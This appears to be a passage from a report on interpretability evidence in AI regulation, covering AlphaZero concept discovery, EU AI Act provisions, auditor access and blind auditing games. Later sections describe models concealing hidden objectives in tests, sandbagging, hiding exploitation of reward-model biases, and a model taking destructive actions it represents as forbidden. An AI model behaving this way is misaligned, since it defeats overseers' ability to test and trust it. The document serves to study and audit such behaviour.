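A harder case for this reply is a feature that people lack the concept to understand and that no instrument can simply make visible. Chess is a good place to look for such a feature, because programs play far better than people and their moves are easy to score. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts.

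Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They define a concept as a direction v in its activation space. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. They searched for the v with the smallest total of absolute entries that satisfies

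v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) Unlike a probe, this needs no human labels.

Most directions found this way were not useful, and fewer than 2 in 100 passed both of the tests used to filter them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions that fitted the concept, trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them, and tested this student on the rest. Students improved more with these positions than with random ones from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only directions that could be reconstructed better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

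Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
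| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these rises and falls imply a standard error of at least about 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

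It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may only have primed the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though they consider this less likely in such experienced players. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped settle this, as the equivalent comparison did for the student networks.

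The concepts found in AlphaZero can be hard to label. In a puzzle for one of them, a grandmaster chose the natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero pushed a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. The researchers say it isn't clear exactly what the two plans have in common. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4.

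This is some evidence that people can learn to use a concept that nobody can yet put into words, so a feature without a label isn't necessarily beyond human understanding. But a grandmaster who matches AlphaZero's moves may not have learned the same concept that the direction encodes. Each grandmaster saw only four worked examples per concept and could have learned any pattern the examples shared, just as the top 20 pictures for the dog unit fit "dog", "fur" and "collar" equally well.

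## What AI rules ask for and what assessors can inspect

Much of the debate about using interpretability in regulation concerns the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act. The Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the "deployer", such as a hospital that uses it. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine, must meet requirements for transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

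### Transparency, oversight and robustness

Suppose a company sells hospitals a network that detects disease in chest X-rays. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the company to make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The company must also supply instructions that give the system's intended purpose, the accuracy and robustness measured in tests, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and robustness. When appropriate, the instructions must include performance for particular groups of people. The hospital might therefore learn that the network misses more disease in one group of patients than in another. But Article 13 doesn't require the company to find out whether the network encodes race or uses it to make predictions.

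The article does require the instructions to describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could plausibly conclude that the requirement does not apply.

A finding about the network's cues could still matter under Article 13. Lotter found that networks predicting race from X-rays were partly picking up the view of the chest and how the image was processed. If the company discovers that its diagnostic network relies on the same cues, a difference in how a hospital takes X-rays is a known circumstance that could affect accuracy, and it would belong in the instructions.

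The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or stop it. Under Article 14(4)(c), they must also be able "to correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available.

"Correctly interpret" has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, a radiologist needs to know only that, for example, 80% of past patients with a score of 0.8 had the disease, which test records can establish. On the stronger reading, the radiologist also has to know what in the image produced the score, so the provider would need a faithful explanation. The article doesn't specify which reading applies, but it requires all these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which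 favours the weaker one.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts correct interpretation of outputs among the key requirements for human overseers. An assessor could therefore test it on people, for example by showing radiologists a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and recording how they interpret them. Even on the weaker reading, a provider has a reason to check its explanation tools, because a radiologist who trusts a misleading saliency map may misinterpret the output.

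The European Commission's text of *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", against adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make the model err. It doesn't set a perturbation budget, and robustness has no definite meaning without one. The adversarially trained network that Crawford and colleagues tested did well at a small budget and badly at a large one, so it could pass or fail depending on the budget an assessor chose. The Act leaves that choice to benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the requirement as resilience against disruptions to performance, and identify shortcomings in the provisions that they hope standards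 can address.

Article 15 concerns how well a system withstands attacks. A company doesn't have to determine why its system is vulnerable, such as whether the network relies on non-robust features or suffers from superposition, and it could meet part of the requirement by detecting and rejecting altered images. The compliance checklist *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists documentation of accuracy, error rates and limits, along with reports of robustness and cybersecurity tests.

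The Act comes closest to addressing a network's internal workings in Annex IV, which sets out the technical documentation for high-risk systems. The documentation must cover the system's general logic and "the relevance of the different parameters". The provider writes this description, and the annex doesn't require any experiment to show that the network computes as described.

### General-purpose models and the dates

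*Article 55* applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that this threshold is under review. Providers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, including their sources. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, which here covers any organised attempt to make the model misbehave, not only tiny changes to an image. If probes or causal interventions became standard evaluation tools, Article 55 could arguably require them without being reworded.

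These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The high-risk duties don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

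| Provision | What the provider has to supply | Does it require a claim about internal representations? | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 13 | Instructions, test results, and explanatory information where applicable | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 14(4)(c) | A system whose overseers can correctly interpret its output | Only on the stronger reading | December 2027 or August 2028 |
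| Article 15 | Declared accuracy, and measures against errors and attacks | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 55 | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and risk assessment | Not at present | August 2025 |

### California, Illinois and medical devices

California's SB 53 covers developers of the most capable models. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises it as requiring a public report on how a developer assessed catastrophic risks, and notice of critical incidents within 15 days. On that summary, the law requires documents but does not cover what a model represents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. The value of these audits will depend heavily on whether auditors can examine the model itself or only check that a company followed its own procedures.

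In Europe, notified bodies do much of the checking of medical devices. These are independent organisations that governments authorise to assess products before they go on sale. A manufacturer often can't sell a device without their certificate, although they aren't regulators. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from their European association, says notified bodies will need access to manufacturers' data sets and, if necessary, to independent data sets for additional testing.

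Extra testing of this kind could expose a shortcut in the X-ray network without anyone looking inside it. If the network relies on how one hospital takes its X-rays, its accuracy should drop on images from a hospital that takes them differently. The test wouldn't identify the cue, but the second hospital would know not to expect the advertised accuracy.

### Levels of access

Assessors can test a claim about a model only if they have the access that the test requires. Seth and Sankarapu use a scale of access levels from *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) by Stephen Casper and colleagues. The table's last column applies these levels to the earlier classifier, which might tell cats from elephants by outline or by fur.

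| Access | What the assessor gets | What it could reveal about the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Querying the model ("behavioural") | Its answers to chosen inputs | Whether it labels a cat's outline filled with elephant skin "cat" |
| Reading documentation ("outside-the-box") | Descriptions of the design, training data and developer's tests | Whether outline and fur ever occurred separately in training |
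| Seeing activations ("grey-box") | Internal activity, and sometimes gradients | Whether a probe can recover fur from a layer |
| Holding the weights ("white-box") | The whole model, and in their definition also the training data and process | Whether changing the fur information changes the label, and how a randomised copy compares |

Seth and Sankarapu rank these levels from lowest to highest, but someone can have documentation without being able to query the model, or be able to query it without having documentation. Their top level, "state-embedded" access, is defined by who inspects the model, a government using its legal powers, rather than by what the inspector can see.

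An assessor who can read a network's activations but not change them can train a probe, but can't intervene to test whether the network uses what the probe found. Who chooses the inputs also matters. If the developer supplies activations only for ordinary photographs, an animal's outline always matches its fur, and no analysis of those activations can separate the two.

Developers have reasons to withhold weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. As a compromise, the assessor could run tests inside a trusted execution environment, which is secure hardware that keeps the weights confidential. Seth and Sankarapu think this is already feasible for probes and small interventions on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but they say it still takes too much extra computation for models with more than 405 billion. Some comparisons also require the model as it was before safety training,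 which developers may be even less willing to share.

### What the law lets assessors see

The AI Act gives assessors more power than its wording on transparency might suggest. The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* sets out how a notified body examines a high-risk system. Where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for more evidence, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can also obtain the trained model and its parameters, but only after a reasoned request and once all other reasonable ways to verify conformity have proved insufficient.

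The annex covers only assessments that a notified body carries out under its procedure. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, assess their own systems without a notified body.

The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when documents and other information are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

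The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, describes access in more detail. Access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. That appears to cover reading and changing activations. Access may extend to every level that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging, which would stop the provider from seeing how its model was being tested.

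This kind of access would be enough for nearly all the methods interpretability researchers use, provided the Commission had people who could apply them. Independent experts may be hard to find. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the organisations with the most experience testing these models gained it largely through agreements with the companies that make them.

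### What outside evaluators have in practice

Before releasing a model, some developers voluntarily let outside organisations test it. Seth and Sankarapu describe the arrangements of four of them:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced models. It mostly queries them, with voluntary grey-box access to some.
- METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. It queries models under confidentiality agreements.
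- Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming. It queries models and receives supplementary documentation.
- FAR.AI tries to defeat the safeguards around models, with some additional access for particular projects.

None of the four routinely publishes evidence about a model's internal workings that others could reproduce. An evaluator may see more than it can publish, but a regulator who relies on the published reports has evidence almost entirely about behaviour. Orgad and colleagues point out that safety concerns about powerful models motivate much interpretability research, yet most of its methods need weights and activations that the owners of those models keep private.

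In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators don't automatically see a model's activations or weights, so how much these pledges help in testing claims about representations depends on the access the companies grant.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, argue that laws now presume evidence about models that outside assessors can't obtain. They call this the "audit gap". They are mainly concerned with claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing gives the same answers as a model that never had one, so assessors can't use the answers to tell the two apart.

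Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective, half of those conceal it perfectly in tests, and the tests always expose the other half. A model that passes is either one of the 5% that conceal an objective or one of the 90% that have none, so the probability that it has a hidden objective is 5/95, or about 5.3%. The tests have nearly halved the probability, which is useful, but more tests of the same kind can't reduce it further. Inspecting the model's internal activity might reduce it further, if the method can detect a concealed objective.

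As evidence that it might, Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which several teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the tools.

They accept that behavioural tests are adequate for many other claims, including bounds on bias and robustness, but the boundary is less clear than they suggest. The robustness bound "No change within 8/255 makes this network misread an X-ray" is also a claim that something doesn't exist. Failing to find such a change doesn't prove the claim, because a stronger attack might succeed. The standard strong attacks use gradients, which an assessor who can only query the model doesn't receive. Internal access can therefore matter even for a claim purely about behaviour.

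### Checking the grades

To show how widespread the gap is, Seth and Sankarapu grade 21 laws, guidelines and other policies. For each one, they compare the access that the accepted evidence requires with the access that outside evaluators routinely have. A policy is Green if evaluators have enough access, Amber if special arrangements could provide it, and Red if nobody provides it at scale.

Seth and Sankarapu give Amber to Article 55 and Red to both SB 53 and a group of AI Act provisions that includes Article 14. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a set of software tests with a questionnaire, is partly Green, because most of what it covers can be tested from outside. They acknowledge that the grades involve judgement and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal texts.

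Their rule doesn't seem to produce these grades. For both Article 55 and SB 53, they assume assessors can query the model and read documentation. They also say that Apollo Research already has both kinds of access, so the rule should give the two laws the same grade, Green. A diagram in the same paper puts SB 53 at a higher level of access than the table does.

The Red grade for SB 53 comes from a different comparison. Seth and Sankarapu first list the absence of dangerous properties as an *implicit* assumption behind the required report. A few lines later, they treat the absence of hidden objectives as a claim that the statute requires. Their own summary lists only a report and incident notices as explicit requirements. They also say incorrectly that SB 53 has no civil penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

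The paper's argument about Article 14(4)(c) is better supported, since the article sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation has to be. But the paper presents the article as a demand on human overseers, when it requires providers to enable overseers to interpret the system's output "as appropriate and proportionate".

The paper also states that verifiers under current law have only behavioural access. When it appeared in May 2026, the AI Act already provided for more access, but the relevant powers did not yet apply. The Commission's powers under Article 92 have applied since 2 August 2026, and the July regulation makes explicit that they can extend to weights and system state. Notified bodies' access under Annex VII will matter in practice only once the high-risk duties apply. The remaining gap is mostly between legal powers and ordinary practice, because notified bodies can demand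 a model only as a last resort, the Commission needs grounds for an evaluation, and voluntary evaluators get what companies choose to give them.

### Complying without a representation claim

Seth and Sankarapu say that a developer can comply with SB 53 even if no one can verify the underlying safety claim. A developer can reply that it has supplied the tests and documents the laws require and that no evidence is missing, and they accept much of this.

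For the X-ray network, the reply is largely convincing. A hospital mainly needs to know how often the network is wrong, for which patients and under what conditions, and well-designed tests can measure that. Seth and Sankarapu respond to a similar argument about aviation and medical devices by saying that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits their operating conditions. Their point is fair for a general-purpose model, which might receive almost any request, but it applies less to a network that only reads chest X-rays. Still, a neural network inside a medical device can fail in ways nobody anticipated.

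The reply is weaker for Article 55, which requires providers to assess possible systemic risks and their sources. One possible source is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Providers don't have to prove that a model has no hidden objective, but if they relied only on its answers, their assessment would be incomplete unless they stated that those answers can't rule one out.

Providers can also make claims about a model's representations when no law requires them to. The instructions for the X-ray network might state that it "does not use race". Article 13 requires the information in the instructions to be correct, so even a voluntary claim could be a breach if it is false. A notified body working under Annex VII could then ask for further evidence, and would have to judge whether a search that found no sign of race in the activations was enough to support the claim.

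## What would have to be shown before a regulator could rely on a learned representation

Suppose a company sells a network that scores chest X-rays for lung cancer and states that it "relies on the lesion and not on scanner marks". The lesion is the patch of abnormal tissue, and scanner marks are anything the equipment adds to the picture, such as letters in a corner or a faint pattern from the image-processing software. If most of the training X-rays with cancer came from one clinic with its own scanners, for example, the network could learn to predict cancer from that clinic's marks instead of the lesion.

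### Three claims in one sentence

The company could be making any of three claims, in rising order of difficulty:

- The network encodes the lesion, meaning that its activations contain information about whether one is present.
- The network's score depends on the lesion, so changing that information changes the score.
- The network has no mechanism by which scanner marks affect the score.

A well-controlled probe can support the claim that the network encodes the lesion. Showing that the network's output depends on the lesion requires an experiment that changes the lesion, in the X-ray or in the activations, and leaves everything else alone. The claim that the network doesn't use scanner marks covers every route through the network and every X-ray it might receive. One counterexample refutes this claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove it.

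The company claims that the score depends on the lesion and not on the marks. These are two claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. A network that calculates its score as 0.6 × lesion + 0.4 × marks would pass any test of whether the score depends on the lesion, even though the score also depends on the marks.

If a layer contained no information about the scanner, and every route to the score ran through that layer, scanner marks could not affect the score. But it is hard to show that a layer contains no such information, because probes can miss it. It is often easier to design the system so that the marks never reach the network. If the software blacks out the corner before the network receives the picture, letters in that corner can't affect the score, and an assessor can confirm this without interpretability research. Blacking out doesn't work for a faint pattern that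 also covers the lesion.

For a pattern like that, the company could make a narrower claim: "When we reprocess an X-ray with the software of any of these six scanners, the score changes by more than 5 points out of 100 in fewer than 1 case in 1,000." An assessor can test this claim, and it may be enough for a hospital that owns one of the six scanners, although it doesn't exclude every mechanism.

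### Eight conditions

The conditions below are drawn from several sources, and no single source proposes all of them. Most of the sources are about language models, not medical images.

1. The claim is precise enough to fail. Seth and Sankarapu would accept only claims that an assessor can settle on test cases that the assessor controls.
2. The label given to a representation predicts what the model does with new and unusual inputs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations this way.
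3. Changing the representation changes the decision as predicted. Seth and Sankarapu ask for such an experiment.
4. The developer measures how much of the computation the explanation leaves out. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, recommends judging explanations by how much error they accept in exchange for simplicity.
5. The finding holds across methods, training runs and updates to the model. Orgad and colleagues ask for results that hold across settings and random starting weights, and a regulator would have to add updates because companies change their products.
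6. The finding holds for the worst inputs as well as typical ones. Rao separates average from worst-case error, and Seth and Sankarapu want adversarial tests.
7. The internal evidence adds something to behavioural tests. Orgad and colleagues ask interpretability methods to beat standard alternatives.
8. Someone independent of the developer reproduces the finding, as Seth and Sankarapu propose.

### A precise claim and a label that predicts

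Researchers can already make claims precise enough to be proved false. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that finds surprising behaviour in language models, edits the prompt and counts how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers count a claim about an edit as true if the edit changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changes the rate by at most 15 points. An assessor could test the X-ray network in the same way by copying the letters from one picture to another and recording how the score changes.

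Labels do much worse. Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change a particular behaviour of another model. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that describe the other model's activations in words, including sparse autoencoder features with written labels. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour. But a search of one tool's output found explicit statements that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

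The experiment suggests that a correct description of what a model encodes helps little in predicting what its decisions depend on. It excluded tools that change activations because they could come close to running the edit itself, so its results are not evidence against causal interventions.

### Causal evidence and the part left unexplained

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot scheme that requires three kinds of evidence. Their example is a language model's refusal to help make bioweapons. A probe must identify the relevant prompts with an AUC of at least 0.95. Disabling the components said to cause refusals must lower the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. A comparison with the model before safety training must show that the mechanism appeared during that training. Someone other than the developer sets the minimum values in advance.

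Requiring three methods to agree guards against a flaw in any one of them, but not against a flaw in the data they share. If every X-ray with a lesion came from the cancer clinic, a probe for lesions might instead detect the clinic's scanner. Disabling what the probe detects would still lower the score, and the mechanism would still have appeared during training on cancer, so all three tests would succeed for the wrong reason. The assessor needs X-rays in which lesions and scanner marks vary separately, just as testing the cat and elephant classifiers required hybrid pictures.

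The share of a layer's variance that an explanation accounts for can also mislead. Suppose that one direction in the layer tracks the lesion, with a standard deviation of 1, and a perpendicular direction tracks the scanner, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An explanation based only on the lesion direction accounts for 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%, of the layer's variance. But if the final weights on the two directions are 1 and 10, each contributes equally to the variation in the score, and the explanation accounts for only half of it. The sparse autoencoders in the earlier comparison of vision transformers left 10% to 29% of the variance unexplained, more than enough to include a scanner signal of this size. A more relevant measure is how little the score changes when researchers replace the layer's activity with the explained part alone.

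Rao proves that any explanation simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. Here, a function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a simpler explanation matched the model on every input, its program would also compute the model, yet be shorter than the shortest program that does so, which is impossible. Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once.

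The theorem doesn't show that the errors are large or that they affect inputs anyone cares about. An explanation might fail only on pictures of static. The theorem also concerns explanations that stand in for the whole model, and a regulator may need only a short statement, such as "The letters in the corner never affect the score," which can be exactly true of a very complicated network.

### Stability across training runs and updates

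Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) come closest to the X-ray case in *How to train your model organism*, although their models read text. They trained many copies of the open language model Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical exam questions with a planted bias toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively or giving Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor then tried to identify the bias in each of 163 models. Three tools that use a model's internal activity all helped the auditor find the racial bias, but one made it worse at finding the age bias.

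The way the researchers trained a model also affected what the tools detected. Among models with the race bias, those that kept more of their medical accuracy showed more signs of the bias in their activations (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those that remained better at conversation showed fewer signs of it (−0.40). Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 published models with a simple hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. Retraining left the rule unchanged but affected how well one tool recovered it, and the tool improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most.

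These are correlations, but they mean that a tool may expose a rule in one model and miss the same rule in another. The same could happen when an approved network is updated, since further training could change what a tool can detect without changing the network's accuracy. Sparse autoencoders add to the problem because two runs on the same model can share as few as 30% of their features. A regulator would have to repeat the tests on each new version before assuming that an earlier finding still holds.

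### Worst-case inputs and formal proofs

An attacker could change an X-ray in ways a radiologist wouldn't notice, yet alter the model's score or the activity a probe uses to detect a lesion. Testing can cover only a few of the possible changes.

A mathematical proof can cover every change to an input within a set limit. The simplest kind tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can reach. In the earlier example of a unit with 150,528 weights of ±0.01, it shows that no change within 8/255 can shift the unit's sum by more than about 47. In deeper networks, the ranges soon become too wide to be useful. Suppose two units always compute the same number between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but a method that tracks each unit separately can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. Exact methods avoid this by considering which units are on and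 off together, but the number of combinations can double with every added unit.

Guy Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017) proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. Later tools can handle larger networks, but the largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2019) obtained a weaker guarantee for a ResNet-50. Their method adds random noise to a picture many times and returns the network's most common answer. With high probability, no change up to a set length can alter that answer. For a length of 0.5, they could guarantee correct answers on 49% of ImageNet test pictures. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour picture, shifts each colour value by about a third of a brightness level.

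In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 very small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They based the proofs on an understanding of how the networks work. Better explanations of the networks allowed shorter proofs, but small unexplained errors accumulated and weakened the guarantees.

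None of these methods could prove that the X-ray network relies on the lesion, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a lesion. A proof could cover a property defined in pixels, such as "no change within this corner moves the score by more than 5 points".

### What 3,000 tests without a failure establish

Behavioural tests can bound how often a network fails. Suppose the company tests 3,000 X-rays, chosen independently and at random from those that hospitals will send. It counts a failure whenever a change of scanner marks moves the score by more than 5 points, and it finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

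(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With no failures in n tests, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million would take about 3 million tests.

The bound gets much weaker if the tests aren't independent. If the 3,000 X-rays came from 300 patients, ten from each, and the network tended to fail on all of a patient's X-rays or none, the company would in effect have about 300 independent tests and a bound of 1%. The bound is also weaker for small groups. If only 60 of the X-rays came from portable scanners, the bound for portable scanners would be about 5%, and there would be no bound for a scanner that produced none of the X-rays.

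Internal evidence could be most valuable for that last scanner. Someone who knew that the network doesn't respond to processing patterns could predict how it would perform on untested equipment. Internal evidence would also help with models that recognise when they are being tested. For such models, according to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), an absence of failures is no longer strong evidence of robustness, because their behaviour in tests isn't a fair sample of their behaviour in use. The paper suggests training probes to tell from a model's activations whether it is in a test, but a successful probe would support only the claim that the activations encode this information.

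### False alarms when failures are rare

Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of a language model's deceptive answers while raising a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones. The value of such a probe to a regulator depends on how rare deception is. If 1 output in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of those would raise about 105 false alarms for each deceptive output it catches.

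| In 1,000,000 outputs | Number | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 100 | 95 |
| Good | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. Catching 99% of the bad outputs would raise that share only to 0.98%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. The pilot's minimum AUC of 0.95 doesn't guarantee a rate anywhere near that low, because AUC summarises performance over all possible alarm thresholds and a regulator needs a probe that works at one very strict threshold.

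A probe like this is still useful for choosing which outputs to check more carefully. An output that triggers an alarm is about 94 times as likely to be bad as an average one. If a second probe had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, 47% of the outputs that triggered both alarms would be bad. But two probes that use the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes.

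An assessor would have difficulty judging the whole model by its total number of alarms. A model with no bad outputs would produce about 10,000 alarms per million outputs, give or take 100 by chance. The model in the table produces 94 more, which is within that variation. Testing more outputs would reduce the effect of chance, but the assessor would then have to know the false-alarm rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

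### Blind audits

Researchers can test whether internal evidence improves an audit by planting a problem in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, in the experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite. Their model had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this. For instance, it would recommend films nobody had asked about because it had learned that reward models score such recommendations highly. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

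*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), also from Anthropic, repeats the game with AI auditors, which can play it many times without remembering the answer. A single auditor succeeded in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success. However, the researchers had used this game to develop the auditors, so the results may be too favourable.

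A larger comparison is less encouraging for interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI auditor with an ordinary chat interface found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, where an attempt succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was correct. The best tool, which needs no access to activations, raised success to 58.0% by using a second language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

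Tools that use internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on the models trained most strongly against confessing. Relevant evidence from a tool did not always help the auditor. For one model that cheated on programming tests, sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better one might make more use of the same evidence.

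*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models with nothing to hide, which makes the game more like a regulator's task. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. A team at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models, two that sandbagged and three that didn't, and gave all five odd habits to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one model correctly, when labeling every model as not sandbagging would have got three right. They had flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging and missed one of the two that were.

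Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the guilty models across many tests, but they also responded to habits such as double negatives. In a second round, the auditors could train the models further and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single worked example was enough to restore a guilty model's full ability, but training sometimes improved innocent models too. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a trial game.

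All these audits used language models with planted behaviours, which may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident. Internal tools have sometimes added a good deal to behavioural tests, but not reliably. A regulator could commission a similar audit for the X-ray network. Engineers would train some copies of the network to use scanner marks and others not to, and assessors would sort them without being told which were which. If 60 copies used the marks and the assessors caught them all, the regulator could be 95% confident that the assessors miss fewer than about 5% of shortcuts of that kind. The share of the other copies wrongly flagged would give the false-alarm rate.

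### Interpretability in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which report on the testing of a new model, and some now include evidence from inside the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes experiments in using several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoder features, as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. At a minimum, this is a claim that the model's activity during these actions encodes information about their being forbidden, but not that this information influenced what the model did. The finding could still help an engineer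 choose a remedy, because clearer rules won't help much if the model already represents the action as against the rules.

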